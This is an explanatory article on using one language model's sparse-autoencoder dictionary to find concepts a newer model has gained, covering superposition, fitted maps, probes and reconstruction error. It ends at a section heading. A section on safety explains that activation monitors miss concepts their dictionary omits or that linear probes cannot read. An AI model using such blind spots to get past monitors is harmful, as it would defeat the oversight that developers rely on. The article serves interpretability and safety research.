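# Detecting concepts a new model has that the reference model lacks

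## Why a fixed dictionary of concepts cannot show what it does not contain

Mechanistic interpretability studies what a neural network computes internally. One of its main products is a dictionary of the concepts that a language model represents, each with a short label. Building a dictionary takes a lot of computation, and developers keep releasing new models, so researchers often use the dictionary from one model, the reference model, to describe another, the new model. The resulting description can only mention concepts in that dictionary. If the new model represents a concept that the reference model lacks, the dictionary has no entry for it, and something else has to appear in its place.

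### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer in a stack of layers, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, usually several hundred to several thousand, called the token's activation at that layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total from the layer below. Most dictionaries describe this running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

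An activation with 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space. The individual numbers seldom mean much alone, because the same number often rises for several unrelated topics. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore look for meaning in the geometry of the whole space. They define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept is expressed. The simplest such structure is a direction. If a model represents "French" as a direction, the activations of French tokens extend far along it, while those of English tokens do not. A researcher can measure how far an activation extends by multiplying each of its numbers by the corresponding number in the direction and adding up the products.

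The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Researchers have found many directions that change a model's behaviour when manipulated, but also concepts that occupy curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces. A dictionary of directions represents the latter concepts badly, even in the model it came from.

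A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and language models seem to represent far more concepts than that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions. Directions that are not at right angles overlap, so a measurement along one picks up part of the others. This interference is tolerable because most features are absent from most tokens. The paper gives an example in which two features share a single dimension, one raising the number and the other lowering it. They cancel only when both are present, which almost never happens if each is rare. A readout that sets negative values to zero then recovers both features almost perfectly, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. Superposition remains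 a hypothesis for large language models, since numbers that respond to several topics can also arise in other ways, but it is why researchers build dictionaries with more entries than the activation has dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its entries

The usual tool for building the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on millions of activations from one layer. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a much longer list of coefficients z, and a decoder, which turns the coefficients back into an approximation of x:

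z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ + c

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most of the coefficients to zero. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a coefficient zᵢ, which measures how active it is on the current token, and a decoder vector vᵢ, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. Training minimises the squared length of the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², while keeping the number of active latents small. Without that limit, the task would be trivial, because a long enough list of directions can rebuild any activation.

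One common way to keep the number of active latents small is the L1 penalty, which adds λ(z₁ + … + zₘ) to the loss, where λ is a constant the researcher picks. Penalizing the number of active latents directly would be closer to what researchers want, but that number does not change when a coefficient changes slightly, so gradient descent cannot use it. The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients. For a single latent whose true coefficient is a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the trained coefficient is too low on every token where the latent is active. The network could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving all coefficients and doubling the length of all decoder vectors, so researchers hold the decoder vectors at length one.

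The other common way avoids the penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixes the average number of active latents per token, k, in advance. For a batch of n activations, the method keeps the n × k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. With 4,096 activations and k = 32, it keeps 131,072 coefficients. Because the limit applies to the whole batch, a token that needs few latents leaves more for the others. In the paper's tests, some tokens used one latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection by batch, so that a token's description does not depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

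A latent learned by the autoencoder may or may not match a feature of the model, so the number of latents can differ greatly from the number of features. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary for Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were ever active. They also cite the release notes of a large public collection of dictionaries, according to which many latents probably overlap and 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

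### Labels and steering

At this stage a latent is a numbered direction without a label. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the reference model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they have in common. Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so a language model reads the passages and writes the labels. Each label summarises when the latent was active in the reference model, on the text the researchers chose. The label stays the same when they apply the dictionary to a different model, even if different kinds of text make the latent active there.

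A plausible label is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A stronger check is steering, in which researchers add the latent's direction to the model's activations as it runs, or subtract it, and observe how the output changes. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives an example from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model by OpenAI. When researchers suppressed a latent that they had linked to refusing copyright requests, the model attempted to reproduce song lyrics that it would normally refuse. When they amplified it, the model treated the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted. Steering can expose a wrong label, but only for a direction that researchers have already found.

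### Reading a new model with the reference dictionary

The easiest case is a new model made by training the reference model further, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Its activations have the same dimensions, and because its training started from the reference model's weights, a given direction usually keeps its meaning. Researchers can then feed the new model's activations straight into the old encoder. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested this on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked tokens, by replacing the instruction-tuned version's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions of them and letting the model continue its computation. A dictionary from the base version did almost as well as one trained on the instruction-tuned version at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, and fell behind only at the deepest layer.

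One can give both models the same prompt and list the latents that are active in only one of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that this list shows where the further-trained model applies an existing concept in a new context. A fixed dictionary has revealed an important change of this kind, but the list can contain only latents already in the dictionary.

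Applying one model's dictionary directly to another fails when the two were trained separately, even if they have the same design and training data. Nothing in training ties a concept to a particular direction, so each model represents concepts along its own directions. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) took dictionaries from copies of Pythia-70m, an open model, and applied them to other copies that had started from different random weights. The reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. After McCann used a single batch of text to fit one rotation between the two sets of activations, the dictionary worked almost as well as on its own model. The models are tiny by current standards, but the result shows that mismatched coordinates can cause a large error even when there is no new concept.

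A rotation cannot connect models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. The general remedy is to fit a map, a matrix plus an offset, that converts one model's activations into the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, run the same text through a small and a large model and fit two maps together, one from large to small and one back. The loss is the squared error of each prediction, plus a penalty when the round trip ends far from its starting point. To read the large model with the small model's dictionary, they map an activation down, apply the dictionary's autoencoder, and map the result back up.

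Chen and colleagues note that, algebraically, the dictionary they transfer can detect and rebuild only what lies in a subspace of the large model's space, and this subspace has no more dimensions than the small model's space. The downward map is also fitted mainly to predict the small model's activations. A concept that only the large model has does not help with that unless it tends to occur together with something the small model represents. The fit will therefore tend to drop the new concept or merge it with the concepts it usually occurs with, before the dictionary is applied. A researcher cannot see this loss by looking only at the mapped activation, and has to map that activation back up and subtract the result from the original.

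### An example with three numbers

Suppose that activations have three numbers and the reference dictionary has two entries, (1, 0, 0) with the label "chemistry" and (0, 1, 0) with the label "French". Further training has given the new model one more concept, perfume-making, in the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The direction has length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and it leans towards chemistry. The new model now processes a French text about perfume, and one token's activation contains 1.5 of the perfume direction and 2 of the French one:

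1.5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.9, 2, 1.2)

A researcher with the reference dictionary has only the sum on the right. The closest match using its two entries is 0.9 of chemistry plus 2 of French, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1.2). The researcher would therefore describe the text as French with some chemistry in it. This description correctly identifies French, but it omits perfume-making and includes chemistry, a concept the activation does not contain.

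The perfume concept contributed a vector of squared length 1.5² = 2.25. Of this, 0.9² = 0.81 (36%) was misread as chemistry and 1.2² = 1.44 (64%) went into the remainder. These shares depend only on the angle between the new direction and the plane of the two entries, so they would be the same if the text were more or less strongly about perfume. The remainder is 23% of the whole activation's squared length of 6.25. It is zero on tokens unrelated to perfume, so a rare concept would barely change the average remainder over a large body of text.

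If the new concept pointed along (0.6, 0.8, 0), the two entries would rebuild it exactly, as 0.6 of chemistry plus 0.8 of French, leaving no remainder. On any single token, the researcher could not tell it from a chemistry text in French. The same is true of every new concept in the dictionary's span, which is the set of all points that weighted sums of its entries can reach.

### Why real dictionaries behave differently

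In the example, a remainder exists because two entries cannot span three dimensions. Real dictionaries have more entries than dimensions. One that Bussmann and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers, had 12,288 entries. Any 768 entries that point in independent directions can reproduce every possible activation exactly if their coefficients may take any value, so a new concept would never have to leave a remainder. In practice it does leave one, because only a few dozen entries may be active at once.

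Adding a third entry, (0, 0, 1), with the label "flowers" makes the dictionary span the whole space. If all three entries may be active, the activation (0.9, 2, 1.2) becomes 0.9 of chemistry, 2 of French and 1.2 of flowers. There is no remainder, and nobody would question the description. If only two may be active, the best choice is French and flowers. The remainder is then (0.9, 0, 0), which is 13% of the activation's squared length and points along chemistry. A researcher who inspected it would conclude that the autoencoder had left out a familiar concept because of the limit on active entries. If only one may be active, the remainder grows to 36%. The new model and its new concept are the same in all three cases, and only the limit differs.

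In practice, the size of the remainder therefore depends on how well a few existing entries can approximate the new concept. Adding entries makes it more likely that one will point in nearly the same direction by chance, so a dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately can also make a new concept harder to detect. The encoder adds its own error because it computes all coefficients in one pass instead of searching for the best combination. Every real dictionary also leaves a remainder on the reference model, so the error on the new model is informative only when compared with the error on the reference model.

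### Where the idea of comparing models came from

Model diffing is the search for differences between two models, named after the "diff" tools that list the lines changed between two versions of a program. Lindsey and colleagues trace the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led the team, presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Later that year, Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) as a systematic way to find what differs between models at the level of high-level concepts, and suggested using it to follow how a model changes during training. In a 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues, including Olah, suggest that because programmers review a program by its changes, one might hope to review a model's safety by how it has changed from a version already in use. Anthropic argues that this would be useful because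 tests that people write can measure only the risks they have already thought of. It compares the approach to a programmer approving an update to a million-line program by reading only the 50 lines that changed.

The analogy with a diff tool holds only in part for a fixed dictionary. A diff tool can print an added line in full because both versions of the program are text in the same programming language. The reference dictionary cannot show an added concept because it has no entry for it. Researchers could train a fresh dictionary on the new model and compare the two lists, but they would have to match and label millions of entries again. Even two dictionaries of the same model can differ if their training started from different random values. Barez and colleagues count this instability among the known failures of the method. Lindsey and colleagues instead proposed the crosscoder, a single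 dictionary that learns from both models at once.

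## What it means for a model to lack a concept

Two dictionaries of the same model can differ, so the model may still represent a concept that is missing from one of them. A researcher who reports that the reference model lacks a concept could be making any of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Here, a concept is a property that a text has or lacks, such as being about perfume. A representation is whatever carries the concept in one model's activations, such as a direction. Two models can represent the same concept differently, so methods that compare activations can find differences between representations, but further work is needed to determine whether a concept is new.

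### Five claims and how to test them

The weakest claim is that the reference model represents perfume-making but the dictionary has no latent for it. To test this, a researcher collects passages about perfume and similar passages about other things, and looks for a latent that is active only on the perfume passages. The researcher also trains a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. If the probe distinguishes perfume passages from the others outside its training set and no latent does, the concept is missing only from the dictionary.

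The reference model may instead represent the concept along a different direction from the new model. In that case, a map fitted on ordinary text should carry the new model's perfume direction to one that picks out perfume passages in the reference model. Steering the reference model along that mapped direction should also have the same effect as steering the new model along the original one.

A concept may also be present in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can read. A decoder here is any function that computes a concept's value from activations. (In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder does this job.) Evidence for this would be a nonlinear probe that succeeds on new passages where the best linear probe fails. But a flexible probe may have learned to recognise a concept such as perfume from its own training examples, using little of what the model computed. *Information-Theoretic Probing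 for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) discusses a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. It compares the probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task, which measures how well the probe can memorise words.

The reference model may also represent a concept but not use it in the behaviour at issue. To show this, a researcher removes the concept from the activations, or swaps in its value from another text, and checks that the behaviour stays the same. A badly aimed intervention could also leave the behaviour unchanged, so the intervention should at least alter something else, such as the model's ability to identify the topic of an article about perfume. Networks can easily contain readable information that they don't use. Shi and colleagues describe how, in suitable random single-layer networks, a simple decoder can read for every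 pair of input features whether both are present, although no training has given the network a use for these combinations.

The strongest claim that a model lacks a concept is that no decoder can read the concept from the model. A pair of texts, one with the concept and one without, would establish this if both led to identical activations. A failed probe would not, because a better probe might succeed. Shi and colleagues give a toy example with three features in two dimensions, whose directions are 120° apart. The directions add up to zero, so an input with all three features at equal strength has the same activation as an input with none.

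### Why the answer depends on the layer and the decoder

For language models, the strongest claim is almost always false, by an argument with three premises:

1. Different texts give the model different activations.
2. Whether a text has the concept depends only on the text.
3. The decoder may compute any function of the activations.

If all three conditions hold, some decoder can detect the concept without error by recovering the text from the activations and then determining whether the concept applies. This is true for every concept and every model, including an untrained one.

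The first premise is easiest to see at the bottom of the model, where a lookup table gives each token its own list of numbers, so anyone with the table can recover the text. For the layers above, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same activation at the last token. The proof covers standard text-predicting transformers that start from random weights and learn by gradient descent. The paper also compares 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion pairs, and finds no two with the same activation.

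Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered the text from the activations of all tokens at one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed activation, then does the same for each later token. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without a mistake, in 28 seconds on average. Their proof assumes exact real numbers, while models compute with finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. But they also found no two different texts with the same activations in models with weights rounded to four bits. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats recovering the text as a problem of efficient computation, since the activations determine what the text is.

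Some concepts violate the second premise. For example, whether a writer was lying may depend on facts that the text does not contain. Pimentel and colleagues prove that activations hold no more information about a property than the sentence they come from, so the activations cannot supply those facts. Such a concept is equally unavailable in both models, so it cannot distinguish the new model from the reference model.

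The third premise is the one to reject. A decoder that recovers the text and then applies its own knowledge of perfume will succeed whatever the model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that a researcher who wants to measure information should always use the best probe available, and that what still needs a definition is how easily a decoder can extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. For a class V of predictors, the usable information that X gives about Y is

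I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error any predictor in V can achieve given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the right answer. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives the standard measure of information, which no processing of X can increase. Processing can increase usable information when V is limited. For example, an encrypted message contains almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code, and decrypting it creates some.

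On this account, a language model represents a concept if its layers have done enough of the work of computing it from the text for a limited decoder to do the rest. Whether they have done enough depends on the decoder's limit and on which layer it reads, so the claim that the reference model lacks a concept is incomplete unless it specifies both. The claim should also specify whether the decoder sees one token's activation or every token's, because before the first layer a token's activation contains no information about its neighbours.

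### Two features in one number, and an exclusive-or

The earlier example of two features in one dimension shows how much the limit matters. Let f₁ and f₂ each independently be 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and let the activation be the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads f₁ as max(h, 0) and f₂ as max(−h, 0) errs only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of it, or 99% at p = 0.01.

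A linear decoder has to predict f₁ as a multiple of h plus a constant. The variance of h is 2p(1 − p), and its covariance with f₁ is p(1 − p), so the best prediction explains exactly half the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. Half the variance of h comes from f₂. As Shi and colleagues conclude, a low score for a linear decoder need not mean that a feature is absent. By contrast, a linear probe that ends in a threshold could answer "present" whenever h is above ½, and it would be wrong about f₁ only with probability p². A sparse autoencoder would also have no trouble, because its encoder can apply the same kind of cut-off at zero.

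A linear probe has more trouble with a concept that is the exclusive-or of two features. Suppose a model represents two features of a sentence along orthogonal directions: a, that it contains the word "not", and b, that the claim would be true without the "not". The sentence is true when exactly one of them holds. For example, "Oslo is not in Venezuela" has a = 1 and b = 0, so it is true. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, truth has zero covariance with both a and b, and the best linear prediction of it is a constant. With a threshold, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly (75%), because no straight line separates the two true combinations from the two false ones. For the same reason, no single latent can be active on exactly the true sentences, however large the dictionary. The nonlinear decoder |a − b| is always right.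 If the next layer computes this value and writes it along a new direction, the model gains a linear representation of truth that it lacked one layer earlier.

Real models may represent some exclusive-ors linearly without needing them. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments in which linear probes could read exclusive-ors from Llama 2 13B, an open model by Meta, even though the model had no apparent use for them. One participant suggests that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, which would make the combination detectable as a by-product. Another tried to replicate the result on a different model. Their probes were over 90% accurate on the individual features but at most 75% accurate on the exclusive-or, no better than a probe that ignores the case where both features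 are present. The evidence is mixed, but if the by-product explanation is right, even an accurate linear probe for a concept can detect something that the model never uses.

In one small trained network, whether researchers could find a concept depended on both the layer and the decoder. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a three-layer network that receives four short lists of numbers and judges whether the first two match and the last two match, or neither pair does. To locate the intermediate answers, which are whether each pair matches, they replaced the part of the activations thought to hold them with its value from another input, then checked whether the output changed as it should. The success rate fell sharply in the third layer when they used a linear map to pick out that part, but stayed close to the maximum in all three layers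 when they used a nonlinear map.

The same paper also shows the problem with always using the stronger map. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. In practice, their nonlinear maps succeeded even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task being tested, completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. Linear maps came close to perfect only once a model had been fully trained. Interventions therefore don't solve the problem, because whether a model "uses" a concept also depends on which maps the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide which maps to allow.

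### Which claims imply which

A larger class of decoders never predicts worse than a smaller class it contains, a property that Xu and colleagues call monotonicity. If no decoder can read a concept, no linear probe can, and if no linear probe can, no single latent marks it. The converses are false, because a dictionary can omit a concept that a linear probe reads easily, and a nonlinear decoder can read an exclusive-or that no linear probe can.

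If no decoder can read a concept from all the activations at a layer, none can read it at any later layer, because the model computes those layers from this one. For the same reason, the concept cannot affect the output from that layer on. Otherwise, whether a model uses a concept is independent of whether a decoder can read it. A model can ignore a concept that has a clear direction of its own, and its next layer can use an exclusive-or that no linear probe can find at the current layer.

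If the reference model has the concept along a different direction, a linear probe trained on that model can read it. A successful probe shows that the concept can be read without a nonlinear decoder, but not whether the dictionary has an entry for it or whether the model uses it.

### A rotated feature and a doctrine

Suppose a new model is a copy of the reference model, except that all activations at one layer are rotated by 45° and the next layer is adjusted to undo the rotation. Both models give the same output for every text. If the reference model represents French along (1, 0) and chemistry along (0, 1), the new model represents French along (0.71, 0.71), and the reference dictionary describes a French text as equal parts French and chemistry. A search for unfamiliar directions would wrongly report (0.71, 0.71) as a new concept. A fitted map would remove this false alarm, as it removed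 the mismatch in McCann's experiment. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) builds this difficulty into a synthetic test of its method by applying a random linear transformation plus an offset to all of one model's concept directions.

The false alarm is harder to remove if training moves only the French feature. When a model has more features than dimensions, the other features usually span the whole space. A linear map that keeps them all fixed must then keep every point fixed, so it cannot move French by itself. The best-fitting linear map will therefore put French in the wrong place, and the concept will still look new. A researcher could find French in both models by training a separate linear probe on each, but would do so only after guessing that the unfamiliar direction might be French.

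Suppose two models both know the doctrine of the divine right of kings. Each can summarise it, recognise texts that argue from it and predict how a believer would reply. When someone asks whether a king may be deposed, the reference model sets out several views, while the new model answers as a believer. Suppose also that steering the new model along one direction produces such answers, but steering the reference model along the corresponding direction does not.

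The reference model knows the doctrine but does not use it to form its own answers. A probe for texts that express the doctrine works in both models, and the reference model uses this knowledge when it writes a summary. Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same distinction for a political feature that they found in Qwen, a Chinese model, but not in Meta's Llama. They claim only that Qwen has a distinct direction for the concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and say this does not imply that Llama is unaware of the concept. Their test carries a direction from one model to the other with a fitted linear map, steers both models and has a language model rate how similar the results are. A low rating could mean that the second model lacks the concept, represents it nonlinearly, or knows it without acting on it.

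One could reply that "this text expresses the doctrine" and "I hold the doctrine" are two concepts, and that the reference model lacks the second. Whether it does depends partly on how we choose to count concepts. If a concept is a property of texts, both models have the same one and use it differently. If a concept is defined partly by its role in producing answers, the new model has gained one. Either way, we still need to explain the change in how the model answers.

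### Which claim matters for safety

The claim about use matters most for deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than the reference model. A model causes harm through its behaviour, and the doctrine case shows that two models with the same knowledge can behave very differently. The claim that a concept is unreadable is too rarely true to distinguish models, and a mere change of direction is harmless. But a researcher has to choose a concept and a behaviour before running the test for use. The test is therefore of little help with a danger that nobody has thought of, and a capability may reuse old features anyway.

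The dictionary and the decoder matter more to someone building a monitor for a model's activations. The monitor will miss a concept that the dictionary omits or that a linear probe cannot read, even if the model uses that concept constantly. A stronger decoder that could find the concept in principle is of little help unless it is practical to run in the monitor.

Researchers can also disagree about how safe an unused representation is. Suppose the reference model represents the steps of a dangerous procedure but never uses them in its answers. Someone assessing the model as it stands may count the capability as absent, while someone who expects others to train it further may worry that a little training would connect the representation to the output. The latter would want to know how easily a simple decoder can read the representation. This worry matters more when anyone can download the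 model's weights than when they stay on the developer's servers.

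## What the reference dictionary leaves unexplained

A researcher who does not know which concept a new model has gained can look for it in the part of each activation that the reference dictionary fails to reconstruct. Every dictionary also fails to reconstruct part of the activations of the model it was trained on, so the first step is to find out what that error normally contains.

### Measuring the error

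To summarise the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, over a body of text, researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A dictionary with an FVU of 0 reconstructs every activation exactly, and one with an FVU of 1 does no better than always guessing the average. The explained variance is 1 − FVU. Shi and colleagues cite an explained variance of at least 65% for Anthropic's dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

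To measure how much the error affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and record the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the cross-entropy rises, the error contained information the model uses to predict the next token.

### How predictable the error is

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the dictionaries' reconstruction error in two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations from 300 passages, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because dictionaries reconstruct those more easily. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

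A regression on x explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error, with the lowest values in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of x or the number of active latents, did much worse. Another regression predicted the whole error vector, which is harder because the direction must also be right. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, and less when dictionaries were wider or used more latents per token.

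Missing concepts would produce this pattern, in which linear functions of the activation x predict both the error and its squared length. Suppose the dictionary has no entry near a direction v, and v is perpendicular to everything else in the activation. The concept then contributes (v·x)v to the error, which is linear in x. The squared length is also linear in x if the missing concepts have perpendicular directions y₁, y₂, … and each has a fixed strength sᵢ whenever it is present. It equals the sum of sᵢ² over the concepts present, which is also the dot product of x with s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …. By contrast, an encoder that switches latents on and off at a threshold makes errors that no linear function can match.

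Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linearly predictable part of the error consists mostly of dense structure and concepts the dictionary has not learned, and that the rest consists mostly of mistakes the autoencoder adds. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the predictable part reached an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the other, and a language model's labels for its latents were about five percentage points more accurate. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the studied model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so leaving out the unpredictable part also makes the predictions worse.

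They also checked the split on artificial activations whose composition they knew, which they made by adding noise to a dictionary's reconstructions. Their estimate of dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the autoencoder's own mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to its output. The check failed when they built the activations from random directions, so the split may depend on how real features are arranged.

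### Wider dictionaries and the fitted floor

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, Engels and colleagues fitted the error of dictionaries of different widths with a curve:

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

The formula gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents, 0.25 for 131,072 and 0.22 for about a million. The part above the floor of 0.186 halves each time the dictionary becomes nine times as wide, so a dictionary would need about 47 million latents to come within 0.01 of the floor.

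Larger dictionaries also mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict a larger dictionary's squared error on each token well by multiplying a smaller dictionary's error by a single constant, though less well the more the sizes differed. In the middle layers, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same.

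Shi and colleagues caution that the value 0.186 is extrapolated beyond the widths anyone measured and does not prove that other methods would hit the same limit. The value also does not follow from superposition, because the known lower bound on interference between overlapping directions applies to linear readouts, and an autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear.

The R² for the error vector is an average over its coordinates, so a coordinate with little variance counts as much as one with a lot. Suppose an error has two coordinates, one with variance 9 and an R² of 0.1, and the other with variance 1 and an R² of 0.9. The average R² is 0.5, but the regression explains only (0.9 + 0.9)/10 = 18% of the total variance. So the paper's summary that about half of the error vector is predictable doesn't necessarily mean that half of its variance is. The unpredicted part also isn't necessarily made up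 of nonlinear features, since it is only what one particular linear function missed.

### What the error can contain

Some of the error comes from concepts that the model has always had. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents had entries for only about 60% of them.

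Another part of the error comes from shrinkage, the tendency of some training methods to make coefficients too small. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. Shrinkage alone would produce an error that points the same way as the activation, but the cosine between the activation and the linearly predicted error was only about 0.5. A shorter reconstruction is also weak evidence of shrinkage, because even the best possible approximation x̂ is shorter than the activation x. Its error e is at right angles to x̂, so ‖x̂‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖e‖², and an unbiased reconstruction that leaves out 19% of the squared length is 10% shorter. O'Neill and colleagues use a better measure, the factor γ for which x̂/γ is closest to x on average. It is 1 for an unbiased reconstruction and below 1 when there is shrinkage.

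Curved features also leave an error. Shi and colleagues describe work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the open models GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. A dictionary can cover a circle with evenly spaced directions. If there are 12 directions and only one may be active at a time, a point on the circle can be up to 15° from the nearest one, which leaves an error of up to sin² 15° = 6.7% of the squared length. With 24 directions the maximum is 1.7%. More latents reduce the error, but each describes only a short stretch of the circle. In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B that Shi and colleagues cite, the explained variance of such features kept rising long after the latents outnumbered the dimensions that the features occupied. On a curve that represented years, most dictionaries had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade.

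Finally, activations may contain dense structure, which spreads over many directions. It could be noise, or information that the model needs on nearly every token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when structure spreads evenly over k perpendicular directions, an autoencoder that keeps only the K largest coefficients captures at most a share on the order of K log k / k. With K = 50 and k = 4,096, this is about a tenth, so most of the structure stays in the error however well the autoencoder is trained. A feature that is active on most tokens is also hard to capture, because its latent would use part of the sparsity budget on almost every token.

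### Why a large error does not indicate a new concept

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained a dictionary for Qwen 2.5 7B on educational web text and applied it to other kinds of text. The model stayed the same throughout, so none of the differences in explained variance can come from a new concept:

| Text | Original dictionary | With a second autoencoder |
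|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| German | 0.559 | 0.733 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 |

The unexplained share was 2.3 times as large on Japanese as on general text because the dictionary had been trained on little Japanese. A researcher who treated large error as a sign of new concepts would therefore wrongly find them even in the reference model.

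The error on the new model therefore needs to be compared with the error on the reference model, token by token. Let r be the reference model's activation on a token, n the new model's activation on the same token, and D the function that encodes and rebuilds an activation with the reference dictionary. Let A be the fitted map from the new model to the reference model and B the map back. Three shares of squared length are then relevant:

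- the reference model's own error, ‖r − D(r)‖² / ‖r‖²
- the fitted map's error, ‖n − B(A(n))‖² / ‖n‖²
- the total error on the new model, ‖n − B(D(A(n)))‖² / ‖n‖²

Suppose these are 0.52, 0.05 and 0.56 on a Russian token. The dictionary's usual error on Russian and the loss in the map account for the large total. If they are 0.28, 0.05 and 0.45 on a token about perfume, the new model's activation contains something that survives the map but that the dictionary rebuilds unusually badly. If they are 0.28, 0.20 and 0.46, most of the extra error arises in the map. The map may have dropped a new concept, or it may do badly on texts about perfume because it was fitted on few of them. Refitting it on more such texts would help to tell which. The two errors can overlap and need not add up exactly to the total, so a total slightly above their sum means little.

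An experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the baseline matters. It compared a dictionary of 768 latents for GPT-2 Small with one of 1,536. The larger dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller one had nothing similar. On tokens where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's average squared error rose from 2.703 to 3.292, an increase of 0.589. But the larger dictionary's error also rose there, from 2.225 to 2.518, although it had the latent. About half of the smaller dictionary's increase therefore came from the tokens being harder to rebuild for other reasons. The pattern was similar for the larger dictionary's 657 latents with no close counterpart in the smaller one.

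### Training a second autoencoder on the error

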